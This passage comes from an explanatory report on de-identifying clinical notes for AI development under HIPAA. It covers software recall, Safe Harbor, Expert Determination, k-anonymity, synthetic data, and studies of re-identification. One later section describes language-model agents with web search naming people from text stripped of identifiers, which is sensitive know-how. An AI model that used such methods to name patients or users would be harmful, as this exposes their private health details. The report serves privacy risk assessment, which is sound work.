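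The discharge summaries are a weaker test than the nursing notes because MIMIC's curators had already removed the real identifiers, and Burkin filled the gaps with invented ones. Most of his lead over the Stanford/Penn tagger came from names he inserted where the type of the missing identifier was unclear. Where the type was clear, both systems found more than 99%.

When Burkin asked the language model to check its own findings, it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers. Checking helped only when the model reviewed the tagger's findings and could not overrule the tagger on places and organisations.

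*Morpheus* (2026) reports a similar result for a layered local system on Greek notes. The system removed 774 of 775 patient names but only 93.4% of 2,977 quasi-identifiers, which are details that can identify someone in combination.

Systems for English notes also miss many locations. Posada and colleagues' SHIELD data set contains 1,381 Stanford notes with 10,229 identifiers, chosen to vary in the patients' age, sex, race and ethnicity and in the type and length of note. None of the four large language models they tested on it found more than 66% of locations. Their small tagger found 79% of hospital names at Stanford but 39% in an older set of notes from elsewhere. A hospital therefore can't rely on a vendor's published recall, and Burkin advises measuring recall on a sample of the hospital's own notes.

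### Identifiers that the answer keys miss

Researchers measure recall against an answer key, a set of notes in which people have marked the identifiers. In August 2026 Palacios and colleagues found that the key can be wrong. They tested eight large language models on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96.0% of them. TiDE, which Stanford built to remove identifiers, found 75.9%, although Palacios's team ran it without the list of patients' details that it normally uses.

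The language models also removed 414 items that the key did not include. These were counted as mistakes, but an expert reviewed 49 of them and judged every one a real identifier. Most were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital, building names and codes for operating rooms. The team corrected the key for the ten notes with the most disagreement, which raised the number of identifiers in them from 1,531 to 1,758. Sonnet's recall on those notes, with a prompt that only described HIPAA's eighteen types of identifier, fell from 97.2% to 84.7% because the corrected key contained more identifiers, while the number Sonnet had correctly removed stayed about the same.

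The fall would be smaller across all 100 notes, because the team chose the ten worst. Safe Harbor also may not cover every local term, since HHS lets hospitals keep the names of doctors and other staff. But a building's name can reveal the city, and the city, a rare childhood cancer and a date may together be enough to identify the child. Naming the local categories in the prompt recovered 48 of the 61 local identifiers that Sonnet had missed, an easy improvement for any hospital that knows its own abbreviations.

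The SHIELD key may have a related weakness. A language model marked the notes before two people reviewed each one, and reviewers who start from a model's suggestions may miss the identifiers that the model missed.

### Patients whose identifiers the software misses more often

Zambare and colleagues trained taggers and small language models on notes with typical American identifiers, then tested them on notes with names, addresses and phone numbers typical of other languages. The BERT tagger's recall, the share of identifiers it found, fell from 99% to 83% with French identifiers, 80% with Mandarin and Hindi, 77% with Spanish and 75% with Bengali. At 75% recall, it misses 25 times as many identifiers as at 99%. An average over all patients would barely show this drop if few of them had such identifiers.

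The test probably overstates the gap for someone with a Bengali name who lives in Ohio, because her address and phone number are American, but her name is the identifier that matters most. The team found little difference between men's and women's names. Training on a mixture of identifiers raised BERT's recall to more than 99% for all five languages, and to at least 98% for a language left out of the training. A hospital should check recall separately for the groups it treats and ask a vendor which names its tagger was trained on.

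### Clinical information that the software removes

De-identification software can mistake "Parkinson's" for a surname and delete it, which removes a diagnosis from the chart without protecting anyone's privacy. To measure such losses, Aghakasiri and colleagues drew 500 wrongful removals from each of several systems and had a computer scientist and a physician review them. Depending on the system, between 14 and 89 of the 500 changed clinically relevant information in referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta, compared with between 252 and 444 in MIMIC discharge summaries. Physicians rated most of the losses as highly significant for every system.

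On the Alberta letters, the large language model Llama 3.3 had the highest share of wrongful removals that mattered medically, at 89 of 500 examined. A combination of a tagger and Presidio had the lowest, at 14 of 500. But Llama made only about 2,400 wrongful removals in total, against about 29,600 for the combination, so it probably removed about half as many clinical facts. A developer comparing systems needs both the number of wrongful removals and the share that matter medically.

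### Safe Harbor has no tolerable miss rate

Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove the identifiers, and neither the regulation nor OCR's guidance specifies how many the software may miss. Read literally, the rule disqualifies a data set if one patient's surname remains in a million notes. The words "if it is recognizable as an identifier" help a hospital that leaves in "Newark, NJ", but not one whose software overlooked a surname that any reader would recognise. A hospital could also point to the phrase "sufficient good faith effort" in the guidance from HHS, but HHS used it in an example about removing a patient's occupation, so it is weak support for leaving in names. A hospital that has measured its software's recall at 99% can also hardly claim to believe that it removed every identifier.

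Before releasing notes, hospitals can reduce the number of identifiers the software misses by having it search each patient's notes for the exact name, address and phone number in their databases. This won't catch a misspelling, a nickname or a daughter's name that appears only in the notes.

Reviewers can also read a random sample of the output. If they find no missed names in 3,000 notes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one note in a thousand contains one. A million notes could still include almost a thousand with missed names, so a clean sample can't prove that the hospital met Safe Harbor.

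A low rate of missed identifiers is good evidence for Expert Determination, which requires a very small risk of identification rather than complete removal. Organisations that release notes on a large scale therefore often run the software first and then have an expert assess the result. The expert can consider whether the missed items are mostly dates or mostly names, and whether surrogates (realistic replacements for the identifiers the software found) make the missed ones hard to spot. According to OCR's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), the expert may also consider an agreement that limits who can use the data or forbids attempts to identify patients. The assessment should use the organisation's own notes, and a new version of the software or a new type of note is a reason to repeat it.

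A hospital that can't get an expert's determination that its notes are de-identified can still remove identifiers from them and keep treating them as PHI. It could use the notes to train a model for its own wards as part of its operations, with the same security as before, and a leak would expose far fewer names.

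## De-identifying data by Expert Determination

Expert Determination lets a hospital keep details that Safe Harbor would remove, such as admission dates and towns, if a qualified expert finds that the risk of identifying a patient is very small. On its page about a 2010 meeting with specialists, *Workshop on the HIPAA Privacy Rule's De-Identification Standard*, HHS calls this the statistical approach and says it can cover health information "in any form". An expert can therefore approve a table with real dates, notes from which software has removed nearly all names, or a file of artificial patients.

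### The wording of the test

According to the eCFR, the expert must have "appropriate knowledge of and experience with" generally accepted methods for making information unidentifiable. Statisticians developed many of these methods for agencies like the Census Bureau, which have to publish figures without identifying the people in them. HHS requires no particular degree or certificate. If OCR investigates, it reviews the expert's training, professional record and actual experience de-identifying health information. A statistician on a hospital's own staff can qualify, because the regulation doesn't require an outsider. An engineer who builds excellent medical models but has never measured identification risk probably wouldn't qualify.

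The risk that someone could be identified from the data must be "very small". HHS sets no numerical limit because the risk depends on who receives the data and what other information they can consult, so a limit that suits one release may be wrong for another. The expert chooses a limit for each release and must justify it. Because the regulation refers to identifying "an individual", a low average risk across a million patients may not be enough if a few of them are easy to identify.

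The expert also has to consider what the recipient could learn by combining the data with other "reasonably available" information. HHS's example is voter registration lists, which were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same patient data were riskier in North Carolina. Other sources include obituaries, news reports, social media posts and anything the recipient already holds.

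The "anticipated recipient" is whoever the hospital expects to receive the data. A university team working under a contract poses less risk than a company that holds the same patients' phone locations. If the hospital posts the data on a public website, anyone could be a recipient. HIPAA does not stop a recipient from passing on de-identified data, so an expert who assumes that only one company will see them needs a contract that forbids the company from sharing them. HHS says such a contract can't replace the expert's analysis.

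Finally, the expert must document the methods and results that justify the conclusion, and the hospital must give this report to OCR on request. A one-page certificate stating that the risk is very small would not be enough. A useful report describes the exact data, the recipient and the outside sources the expert considered, and gives the risk before and after any changes.

### How long a determination lasts

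HIPAA sets no expiry date for an expert's determination, but some experts add one because computers improve and new data that could identify patients become available. The expert chooses the period by estimating how quickly this will happen. According to HHS, data already released don't lose their protection just because the period ends, but an expert has to review the data again before the hospital releases more, such as a monthly update. A hospital that wants old copies deleted has to require it in the contract.

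AI developers often want a steady supply of records rather than a single file. In *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, participants asked whether one analysis could cover a whole collection of medical images or whether each new data set needed its own. HHS's guidance refers to determinations about a data set "or the method that generated such a data set", which suggests that an expert can approve a procedure and let the hospital apply it to each new batch. This is safe only while the batches resemble the ones the expert tested. The expert should repeat the analysis if, for example, the hospital opens a clinic for rare diseases.

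Separate releases can also identify patients when combined. In an example from HHS, one file gives detailed locations with ages in five-year ranges, and another gives vague locations with ages in days. Each might be safe alone, but the expert has to make sure that nobody can merge them to identify a patient.

*K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* simulated this problem in chatbot conversations where clinicians revealed general facts about a patient one message at a time, without any Safe Harbor identifiers. By the end, 79.9% of the simulated patients shared their combination of facts with fewer than four other people. Half had reached that point by the seventh disclosure, and sooner if the rarest facts came first.

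### Rating each field

According to the Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method*, the expert estimates how identifiable the data are, agrees on changes with the hospital's data managers, makes the changes and tests the result. The expert repeats these steps until the risk of identifying a patient is very small.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights suggests identifying risky fields by rating them on three properties. Replicability is how consistently a value applies to the person. For example, a birth date never changes, while a blood sugar reading changes by the hour. Availability is how easily someone could find the value next to a name in another source. Distinguishability is how much the value narrows down whom the record could describe.

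Re-identification risk depends more on combinations of fields than on single fields. HHS cites estimates that the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, which is more than 130,000 people. The combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over half the population.

Pilgram, Meurers and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Anonymization*, turned these properties into scores for a German study of 5,217 patients with chronic kidney disease. One of the team, Bradley Malin, had helped OCR develop its guidance. They gave each field from 1 to 3 points per property and treated any total above 5 as risky. The following scores are invented, but they show how the method would work on a hospital's records:

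| Field | Replicability | Availability | Distinguishability | Total | Risky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Admission date | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Yes |
| Sex | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | Yes |
| Blood sugar reading | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No |

Of the 70 fields in the kidney study, six were risky: age, sex, height, weight, body mass index and whether the patient had ever had a kidney biopsy. 98% of the patients had a unique combination of those six values. The team also had to watch for fields that reveal one another. Body mass index is calculated from height and weight, so blurring height and weight achieves little if the exact index stays in the file. The team therefore kept either the index or height and weight.

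### The three conditions for linkage

A record can be unique without identifying the patient. According to HHS, a record can be linked to a patient only if it stands out, another source contains names, and there is a way to join the two. In its example, a hospital's table includes a 15-year-old boy with diabetes whose combination of age, sex and ZIP code is unique. A voter list identifies the adults in the table but not the boy, who is too young to vote, though a school yearbook might identify him.

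Brain scans show why the conditions need separate checks. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026) sorts types of imaging data into three classes. One class, "distinctive," covers data with features that are unique to a person but pose no obvious risk, because using them takes specialist knowledge or advanced technology. Some features are so abstract that nobody has anything to match them with.

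The risk of re-identification depends partly on who receives the data. HHS notes that blood pressure readings, or the minutes between doses of a drug, may be unique to one patient, but that few people have another source containing them. An AI vendor that also works for the patient's insurer or another hospital could have such a source.

The expert also has to decide which group of people to compare a record with. If a data set contains one 25-year-old man from a region where five men of that age live, anyone who finds his record can only narrow it down to those five. If the expert can't find out how many men of that age live there, HHS says the cautious approach is to assume he is the only one and remove the record.

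### A worked example with ten patients

In an invented example, a hospital wants to give the records of ten patients to a company that might know each patient's age, sex and town. The patients come from four towns. Alder and Birch are in North County, and Cedar and Dunmore are in South County. A patient's risk of being identified is 1/k, where k is the number of patients in the table with the same age, sex and town, including that patient. If three patients match, someone who picks one of their records at random has a one in three chance of being right.

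With exact ages and towns, all ten patients are unique, so each has a risk of 1. The last two columns give the risk after the expert replaces towns with counties and exact ages with ten-year or twenty-year bands.

| Patient | Age | Sex | Town | Diagnosis | Risk, ten-year bands (30–39, 40–49 …) | Risk, twenty-year bands (30–49, 50–69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | F | Alder | Asthma | 1/3 | 1/4 |
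| 2 | 34 | F | Birch | Diabetes | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 38 | F | Birch | Migraine | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 46 | F | Alder | Asthma | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 52 | M | Cedar | Lung cancer | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 57 | M | Dunmore | Lung cancer | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 61 | M | Cedar | Lung cancer | 1 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 53 | F | Dunmore | Stroke | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 58 | F | Cedar | Diabetes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 66 | F | Cedar | Breast cancer | 1 | 1/3 |

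Generalisation means replacing values with broader ones. With ten-year bands, the average risk falls to 0.6, but patients 4, 7 and 10 are still unique, so the highest risk is still 1. An expert who looked only at the average would miss this. The average equals the number of groups divided by the number of patients, because each group of k patients adds k × 1/k = 1 to the total.

Suppression means deleting a value, a field or a whole record. If the expert keeps the ten-year age bands and deletes the records of the three unique patients, the remaining records have more precise ages than wider bands would give, but the company loses nearly a third of the data.

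| Version | Patients | Groups | Highest risk | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact age and town | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten-year bands and county | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ten-year bands and county, unique patients deleted | 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Twenty-year bands and county | 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.3 |

A third technique, perturbation, replaces values with slightly wrong ones, for example by shifting each age by up to two years. Averages stay about right, and the ages still look precise. It would do little to protect patient 4, who would still be the only woman in the table near 46.

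These figures apply if the company knows its target is in the table. If it doesn't, it also has to consider everyone outside the table who fits. South County might have 4,000 men between 50 and 69, and any of them could be patient 7. *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets* measured how much this matters in 70 shared data sets. At a limit of 0.1, every record was too risky in 50 of them if the attacker knew the person had taken part in the trial, but in only 8 if the attacker did not. Experts should therefore state which case they assumed. Relatives, neighbours and colleagues often know that someone was a patient at a particular hospital.

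### k-anonymity and its weakness

A data set is k-anonymous if every record matches at least k − 1 others on the fields that a recipient could use to identify someone. The version with twenty-year bands is 3-anonymous because its smallest groups have three patients.

The three men from South County show the weakness of this measure, because they all have lung cancer. A neighbour who knows that the 61-year-old man next door was a patient can look up men aged 50 to 69 in South County and learn his diagnosis without knowing which record is his. Making the group larger doesn't help if everyone in it has the same illness.

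The neighbour has learned exactly what the Privacy Rule is meant to keep private. One could argue that nobody has identified the patient, which is what the rule's test concerns, but HHS tells experts to consider how someone could infer sensitive knowledge as well as how they could link records to names. An expert can require each group to contain several different diagnoses (l-diversity). Here, that would mean deleting the sex field for the six patients from South County, so that the men and women form one group. The neighbour would still learn that the patient has lung cancer, breast cancer or diabetes, or has had a stroke, and could make a good guess at which.

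Grouping works for tables, but for notes an expert has to test what a reader could work out from the text. In *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026), a language model extracts clues from each clinical summary and ranks the people in a database by how well they match those clues. The audit produces a shortlist that contains the real patient with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the shortlist has only three people, the hospital can remove more details or withhold the summary.

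### Risk thresholds in practice

The most common figure is 0.09, the risk of re-identification in a group of 11 (1/11 = 0.0909). Pilgram and colleagues describe it as a recommended limit for sharing data from clinical studies. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* attributes it to guidance that Ontario's privacy commissioner issued in 2016. The European Medicines Agency, which publishes drug companies' clinical reports, used 1/0.09 in a worked calculation in its *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has a rule that hides counts of fewer than 11 patients. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a test of privacy in medical AI agents, used the CMS rule to count a patient as re-identifiable if the leaked details fit ten or fewer patients.

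Other minimum sizes are common. Felix Ritchie, a specialist in statistical confidentiality, writes in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* that ten is a common minimum for published tables and that five and twenty are popular.

| Smallest group allowed | Highest risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | Popular minimum for published tables |
| 10 | 0.1 | Common minimum for published tables |
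| 11 | 0.09 | Clinical trial data; CMS counts |
| 20 | 0.05 | Popular minimum for published tables |
| 33 | 0.03 | Strictest limit that Pilgram and colleagues examined closely |

Neither the Privacy Rule nor OCR's guidance sets a numerical limit on re-identification risk, although *Assessing Local Differential Privacy for Compliance with the Personal Data Protection Law* reports that the rule sets one of 0.33 for sharing with a trusted party and 0.09 or less for public release. The ten patients above could not meet the 0.09 limit under any grouping, because even a single group of ten has a risk of 0.1.

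Ritchie calls the higher minimums "all entirely subjective". The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario classes the "cell size of five" rule as a loosely defined technique, in contrast to systematic methods based on risk. The numbers are still useful because an expert who sets the limit at 0.09 can point to a precedent, while one who accepts 0.33 for a public release has to explain why. But an expert can meet the HIPAA standard without calculating any figure, and in Europe most drug companies have not calculated one. In the European Medicines Agency's analysis of 29 sets of clinical reports on ordinary drugs, companies calculated the risk in only two and judged it qualitatively in 26. In 28, they simply blacked out text.

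### What the changes cost

Pilgram and colleagues measured how much useful information remains after an expert has applied such limits. They generalised the risky fields, allowed the software to delete at most 10% of the records, and produced 200 versions of the kidney data under different limits. They repeated the analyses from a published article about these patients and compared the results.

Under the 0.09 limit, the average risk was only about 1.5%, because the software had to use the same age bands for everyone and so protected most patients more than necessary. The altered data largely reproduced the published results. On average, its confidence intervals (the ranges of plausible values around each estimate) overlapped the original ones by more than 90% at every limit, and only six estimates had intervals that didn't overlap at all. General measures of detail fell much further. By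 one of them, which compares how the values are distributed, the altered data kept between 25.5% and 46.2% of the original information.

The study reproduced averages and percentages for the whole group, which is easier than predicting what will happen to one patient. Broad bands would do more harm to a model that must detect a two-point weight loss over a month. The study also found that the data were more useful when the team knew their purpose in advance. For the kidney analyses, the team could keep the standard body mass index categories and limit age bands to ten years. A hospital should therefore tell the expert what the developer is building, and shouldn't expect one file to suit every project.

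### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that a model generates after learning the patterns in real ones. Vendors sometimes offer them as a way to avoid de-identification, since artificial records don't describe real people. But the term also covers real records in which software has replaced only some of the values, and these still describe real patients.

According to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, lists synthesis (generating artificial records) as a de-identification technique, alongside suppression, generalisation and perturbation. However, a generator can copy a real patient's record almost exactly, and nobody can tell this by looking at the output. Safe Harbor is a poor fit for synthetic records, because removing every date and town would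 defeat their purpose. A hospital that wants to release synthetic records with those details should therefore have an expert test them.

The expert should start by checking whether the synthetic records copy real ones. Suppose the hospital randomly splits the records of 10,000 real patients in half, trains the generator on one half and holds back the other. For each synthetic record, the expert finds the most similar real one. If the generator has learned only general patterns, about half of these matches should come from each group. If 70% come from the training half, the generator has been copying its training records.

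Rare patients need a separate check, because they hardly affect such an average. If only one person in the training data had a hand transplant, the generator may produce an artificial hand transplant patient of the same age from the same county. The expert can have the hospital remove such patients' records before training.

Synthetic data can also expose people by reproducing real patterns accurately. If every synthetic man aged 50 to 69 in South County has lung cancer, the neighbour learns as much as she did from the real table. The expert should also test whether an outsider could tell that a particular patient's record was in the training data. Training the generator with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect the result, reduces that risk.

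An expert's approval of one synthetic file does not extend to the generator that produced it, because a recipient who has the generator can produce millions of records and search them for copies of real patients' records. Whether a model can itself be PHI is a separate question.

Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a related technique in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*. Their software replaced words in 102 intensive care notes with similar words chosen partly at random. With the least randomness, one method left about three quarters of the identifying details in the text. With the most, too little medical information survived to train a model to spot drug side effects. Leakage stayed below 10% only when a language model removed the identifiers before the software replaced the other words. This technique may leak more than a generator that writes new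 notes, because it rewrites real ones, but the results show that text can look machine-made and still identify people.

### Choosing between the two methods

For ordinary tables, Expert Determination costs more than Safe Harbor because it requires an expert, access to the data for testing, often several rounds of changes, and perhaps a later renewal of the determination. The extra cost is easier to justify for a large data set that the hospital will update for years than for a single small file.

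Expert Determination also gives less certainty than Safe Harbor, since two experts can reach different conclusions about the same data, and OCR can question the expert's qualifications or reasoning. Clinical notes are an exception, because software misses some names and Safe Harbor makes no allowance for them.

Expert Determination is usually better for training AI models because it can keep real dates. But an expert may remove details that Safe Harbor allows, such as a rare diagnosis or the state of a patient whose ZIP code area crosses a state border.

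An expert can also attach conditions to a determination. *Semaglutide use linked to lower COVID-19 and influenza severity* used hospital records that a company, nference, had de-identified under an expert determination. The company replaced patient numbers with keyed hashes, and researchers analysed the records on its platform. The determination did not allow them to release the underlying records to anyone checking their work. A developer should ask about such terms before paying for data, because a rule that records must stay on one platform may prevent it from training a model elsewhere.

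Hospitals can combine the two methods, for example by removing seventeen of the eighteen identifiers as Safe Harbor requires and asking an expert to assess the dates. This is probably the cheapest route for a developer who needs no other identifiers, although the expert still has to consider the dates together with the rest of the remaining data.

### Criticisms of the method

Critics object that nobody licenses the experts. A hospital or vendor can choose and pay its own expert, then look for another if the first doesn't approve the data. The vendor usually wants to keep as much detail as possible, and nobody represents the patients. *Hacking HIPAA*, a law review article (Omar, 2020), makes a broader complaint in its subtitle, which refers ironically to "best practices" for avoiding oversight when companies sell identifiable medical information.

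OCR examines the expert's record, but normally only after something has gone wrong. Hospitals can do some of the checking themselves by asking candidates for earlier reports and refusing to let the vendor choose the expert. A licence for experts would be hard to design because the skill draws on statistics, computing and medicine, but the methods are public. *Concepts and Methods for De-identifying Clinical Trial Data* (Institute of Medicine, 2015) describes them at length, and the Sentinel Initiative, a federal programme that monitors drug safety, has a toolkit for finding outside sources and testing whether records link to them.

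A second complaint is that the reports are seldom public, so patients and outside researchers can't check the reasoning. Project Data Sphere (2023), a library of cancer trial data, published an exception, in which an expert explains how they de-identified certain data sets from one contributor. The European Medicines Agency requires drug companies to complete a standard report on how they anonymised their documents, according to its *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’*. HIPAA has no standard form, and a hospital has to show its report only to OCR.

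There is a reason to keep some details secret, because a full report lists the weak points in the data and the sources that come closest to exposing patients. A summary could omit those details and still give the highest and average re-identification risk, the assumptions about the recipient, and the expiry date. HHS could require such a summary without changing the test, and until it does, a hospital can publish its own.

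## Judging whether de-identified records can be traced back to patients

Re-identification means linking de-identified information back to the person it describes. Researchers have tried it on health records since the 1990s. When the records met Safe Harbor, researchers traced between one in 7,500 and one in four, depending mostly on what else they knew about the patients. Those tests used tables, but language models can do similar work on free text and can search the web for the person, so some researchers want HHS to revise Safe Harbor.

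Studies of re-identification support three different claims. Suppose a company receives a de-identified note about Edith Marlow, the invented pneumonia patient. If its staff work out that she probably lives in the countryside, they have guessed a trait. If they use a list of the hospital's patients to find four women who fit the note, they have narrowed the possibilities to a small group. They have named her only if they pick out Edith Marlow and have good reason to think they are right. The Privacy Rule's test is whether someone could identify an individual, so evidence that a model can guess traits doesn't by itself show that a data set fails the test.

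### Governor Weld and the first estimates

In the mid-1990s the Massachusetts agency that insured state employees gave researchers a file on the medical care of about 135,000 people. It had removed the names but left each person's full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, looked for the record of Governor William Weld, who lived in Cambridge, by buying the city's voter list for $20. Six voters shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. She could then pick out his record, with its diagnoses and prescriptions.

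*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits this work with shaping Safe Harbor. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones objected that the voter list omitted many adults in Cambridge, so the match alone couldn't prove that the record was Weld's. Newspaper reports of Weld's collapse at a graduation ceremony in May 1996 helped to confirm the match, so an ordinary employee would have been harder to identify.

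Sweeney went on to estimate that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together single out 87% of Americans. According to *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, a later analysis of the same 1990 census put the figure at 61%. Both are consistent with the "over 50%" that the HHS Office for Civil Rights cites, and far above the 0.04% it gives for the details Safe Harbor allows. This contrast is the best statistical argument for Safe Harbor, but it covers only three fields, and a hospital record has many more. Luc Rocher and colleagues estimated in 2019 that fifteen demographic attributes would single out 99.98% of Americans, though a unique record doesn't identify anyone by itself.

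### Tests on records that met Safe Harbor

About fifteen years ago, HHS's health technology office tested the Safe Harbor standard by comparing some 15,000 hospital records that met it with a commercial marketing file that contained names. The researchers found 216 records with a unique combination of details, and 28 of these seemed to match one person in the file. Only two of the 28 matches were right, and an attacker with the same data could not have told which two. The success rate across all the records was therefore 0.00013. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, cite that rate for the only published attack on health records that met a recognised de-identification standard.

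Researchers who started with better information traced more people. In 2018 Sweeney and colleagues collected newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital, often after accidents, and looked for them in hospital data from Maine and Vermont. After the team cut the data down to what Safe Harbor allows, 8 of 244 people in Maine and 5 of 47 in Vermont still matched a single hospital stay. IntuitionLabs cites another study in which Sweeney correctly named 25% of the participants in a data set that met Safe Harbor. Those data came from a small environmental health study in California that recorded details of people's homes, which public property records also describe.

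These studies all tried to identify people, but their percentages measure different risks. The marketing file contained nothing about anyone's illness, while the newspaper stories gave the injury and often the town. The federal test is a fair guide to what a stranger with a mailing list could do, but the newspaper test is a better guide to the risk for a patient whose illness other people already know something about.

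### Guessing traits from text

Attribute inference means working out an unstated fact about a person from other information. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2023 that language models do it well. They gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. For example, a user who complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably lived in Melbourne, where drivers make them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) point out that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. Models lower the cost of looking for them.

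Jiang's team applied the idea to 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They removed the identifiers with Philter, the rule-based program, then trained a small language model on most of the notes to predict six facts about each patient: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient's ZIP code was richer or poorer than the median, and whether the insurance was public or private. They tested the model on about 17,000 patients who were not in the training data.

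The model beat random guessing on all six attributes, even when trained on only 1,000 notes. It identified the patient's sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, but Safe Harbor lets hospitals release a patient's sex, the year of the note and the type of insurance. The results for month and borough matter more because Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove both. The model predicted the month only slightly better than chance.

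The model did much better on the borough. On a scale where 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 82.8 with the original notes and 78.4 after Philter had removed identifiers, so removing them made little difference. With only the diagnosis, it scored 58.6. Illness, income and insurance all vary between neighbourhoods. Some of the signal may also come from hints about which of the system's three sites treated the patient, and some from identifiers that Philter missed, since Burkin found that it left part of many identifiers in place.

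Jiang and colleagues conclude that deleting details can never fully separate a useful note from the person it describes. In their example, a note says a patient is pregnant and loves dressage, a costly equestrian sport. Neither detail is on Safe Harbor's list, yet together they suggest a woman in a wealthy neighbourhood. The argument is sound but limited, because a neighbourhood contains many people and this inference alone does not single out the patient.

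### Narrowing to a small group

The NYU team then tested how likely an attacker would be to identify a patient from the guesses. They filtered a list of patients by the six predictions and picked one person at random from those who remained. In the best case, they had a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient, about one in 300. Guessing the most common value for every trait gave a 0.0091% chance, about one in 11,000.

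This result shows that an attacker can narrow the group of patients a note might belong to. Someone who repeated the exercise for 300 notes would get 300 names, about one of them correct, and have no way to tell which. The attacker would also need a complete list of the hospital's patients and a large set of notes with known answers for training. Jiang's team acknowledge both assumptions but argue that the real risk could be higher, because an attacker would check social media to shrink the group further instead of picking at random.

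They also apply the 0.34% to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and warn that more than 800,000 people are exposed. That would be a fair estimate only if an attacker held notes and full patient lists for all those city residents, so it is a poor guide to how many patients anyone could name.

At another New York medical centre, researchers built a language model to match redacted notes to patients. Even after the best of three removal tools had masked every identifier it found, the model matched 9% of the notes to the right patient. That is far above 0.34%, which suggests that the six traits capture only part of the identifying information in a note.

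*K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* used simulated chatbot conversations to study how the facts in a conversation narrow down who the patient could be. By the end, 64.6% of the artificial patients were the only person in the database with their combination of facts. But the database held 133,262 people, and a combination that is unique among them may fit dozens of people in a state. The researchers caution that narrowing a patient down to a small group is not the same as identifying them.

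### Naming people from what they wrote

The strongest evidence that language models can identify people from text stripped of direct identifiers comes from outside medicine. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, an online forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, summarised each person's posts and had an AI agent with web search try to identify the person. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

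The team also tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the system so that 99% of its answers would be correct, it found 45.1% of the people. An older statistical method, designed for film ratings, found 0.1%.

People who link their accounts probably care less about anonymity than most, which makes them easier to find. Interviews that Anthropic published after removing some details are a more realistic test, because the participants expected to stay anonymous. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports the first attempt, which identified 6 of 24 scientists by matching the projects they described to their published papers. Lermen's team identified 9 of 33 and judged two further matches to be wrong. Both teams chose scientists who had talked about specific research. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) covers all 1,250 interviews,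 including those with office workers and people in creative jobs, and reports 43 matches (3.4%). Nobody has a list of the true names, so all these figures depend on the researchers' own checks.

To avoid that problem, Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had discussed their lives publicly on Reddit. The best systems named the real person behind about 48% of the interviews. Some models named between 15% and 28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. For the six strongest systems with web search, between 18% and 45% of the names were correct, but this rose to between 89% and 97% when only high-confidence names were kept. This matters because the attackers in the federal test and the NYU study had no way to discard their wrong answers.

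Wen and Li found that their defences gave only limited protection. They masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews where at least one system had identified the person, and at least one system could still do so in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, although several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

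Unlike most patients, each of these people had a public profile, publication or personal website that described the same things as the text. Most people's illnesses appear nowhere online, but some are described in obituaries, fundraising pages, local news and patient forums. The amount of overlap also matters. In another of Lermen's tests, the system matched 3.1% of Reddit users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A patient with twenty linked notes and a fundraising page is more like the users who had mentioned ten or more films. Lermen's team also cite a study in which even the best models struggled to name people in anonymised court decisions. None of these teams had an agent search the web for the subjects of real hospital notes, so the rate at which an agent could name patients is unknown.

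### Whether the studies give a hospital actual knowledge

A hospital that relies on Safe Harbor must not actually know that someone could identify a patient from the remaining information. OCR does not count having read studies of re-identification as such knowledge. The studies of forum users and interviews don't change this, because they concern text from people other than the hospital's patients.

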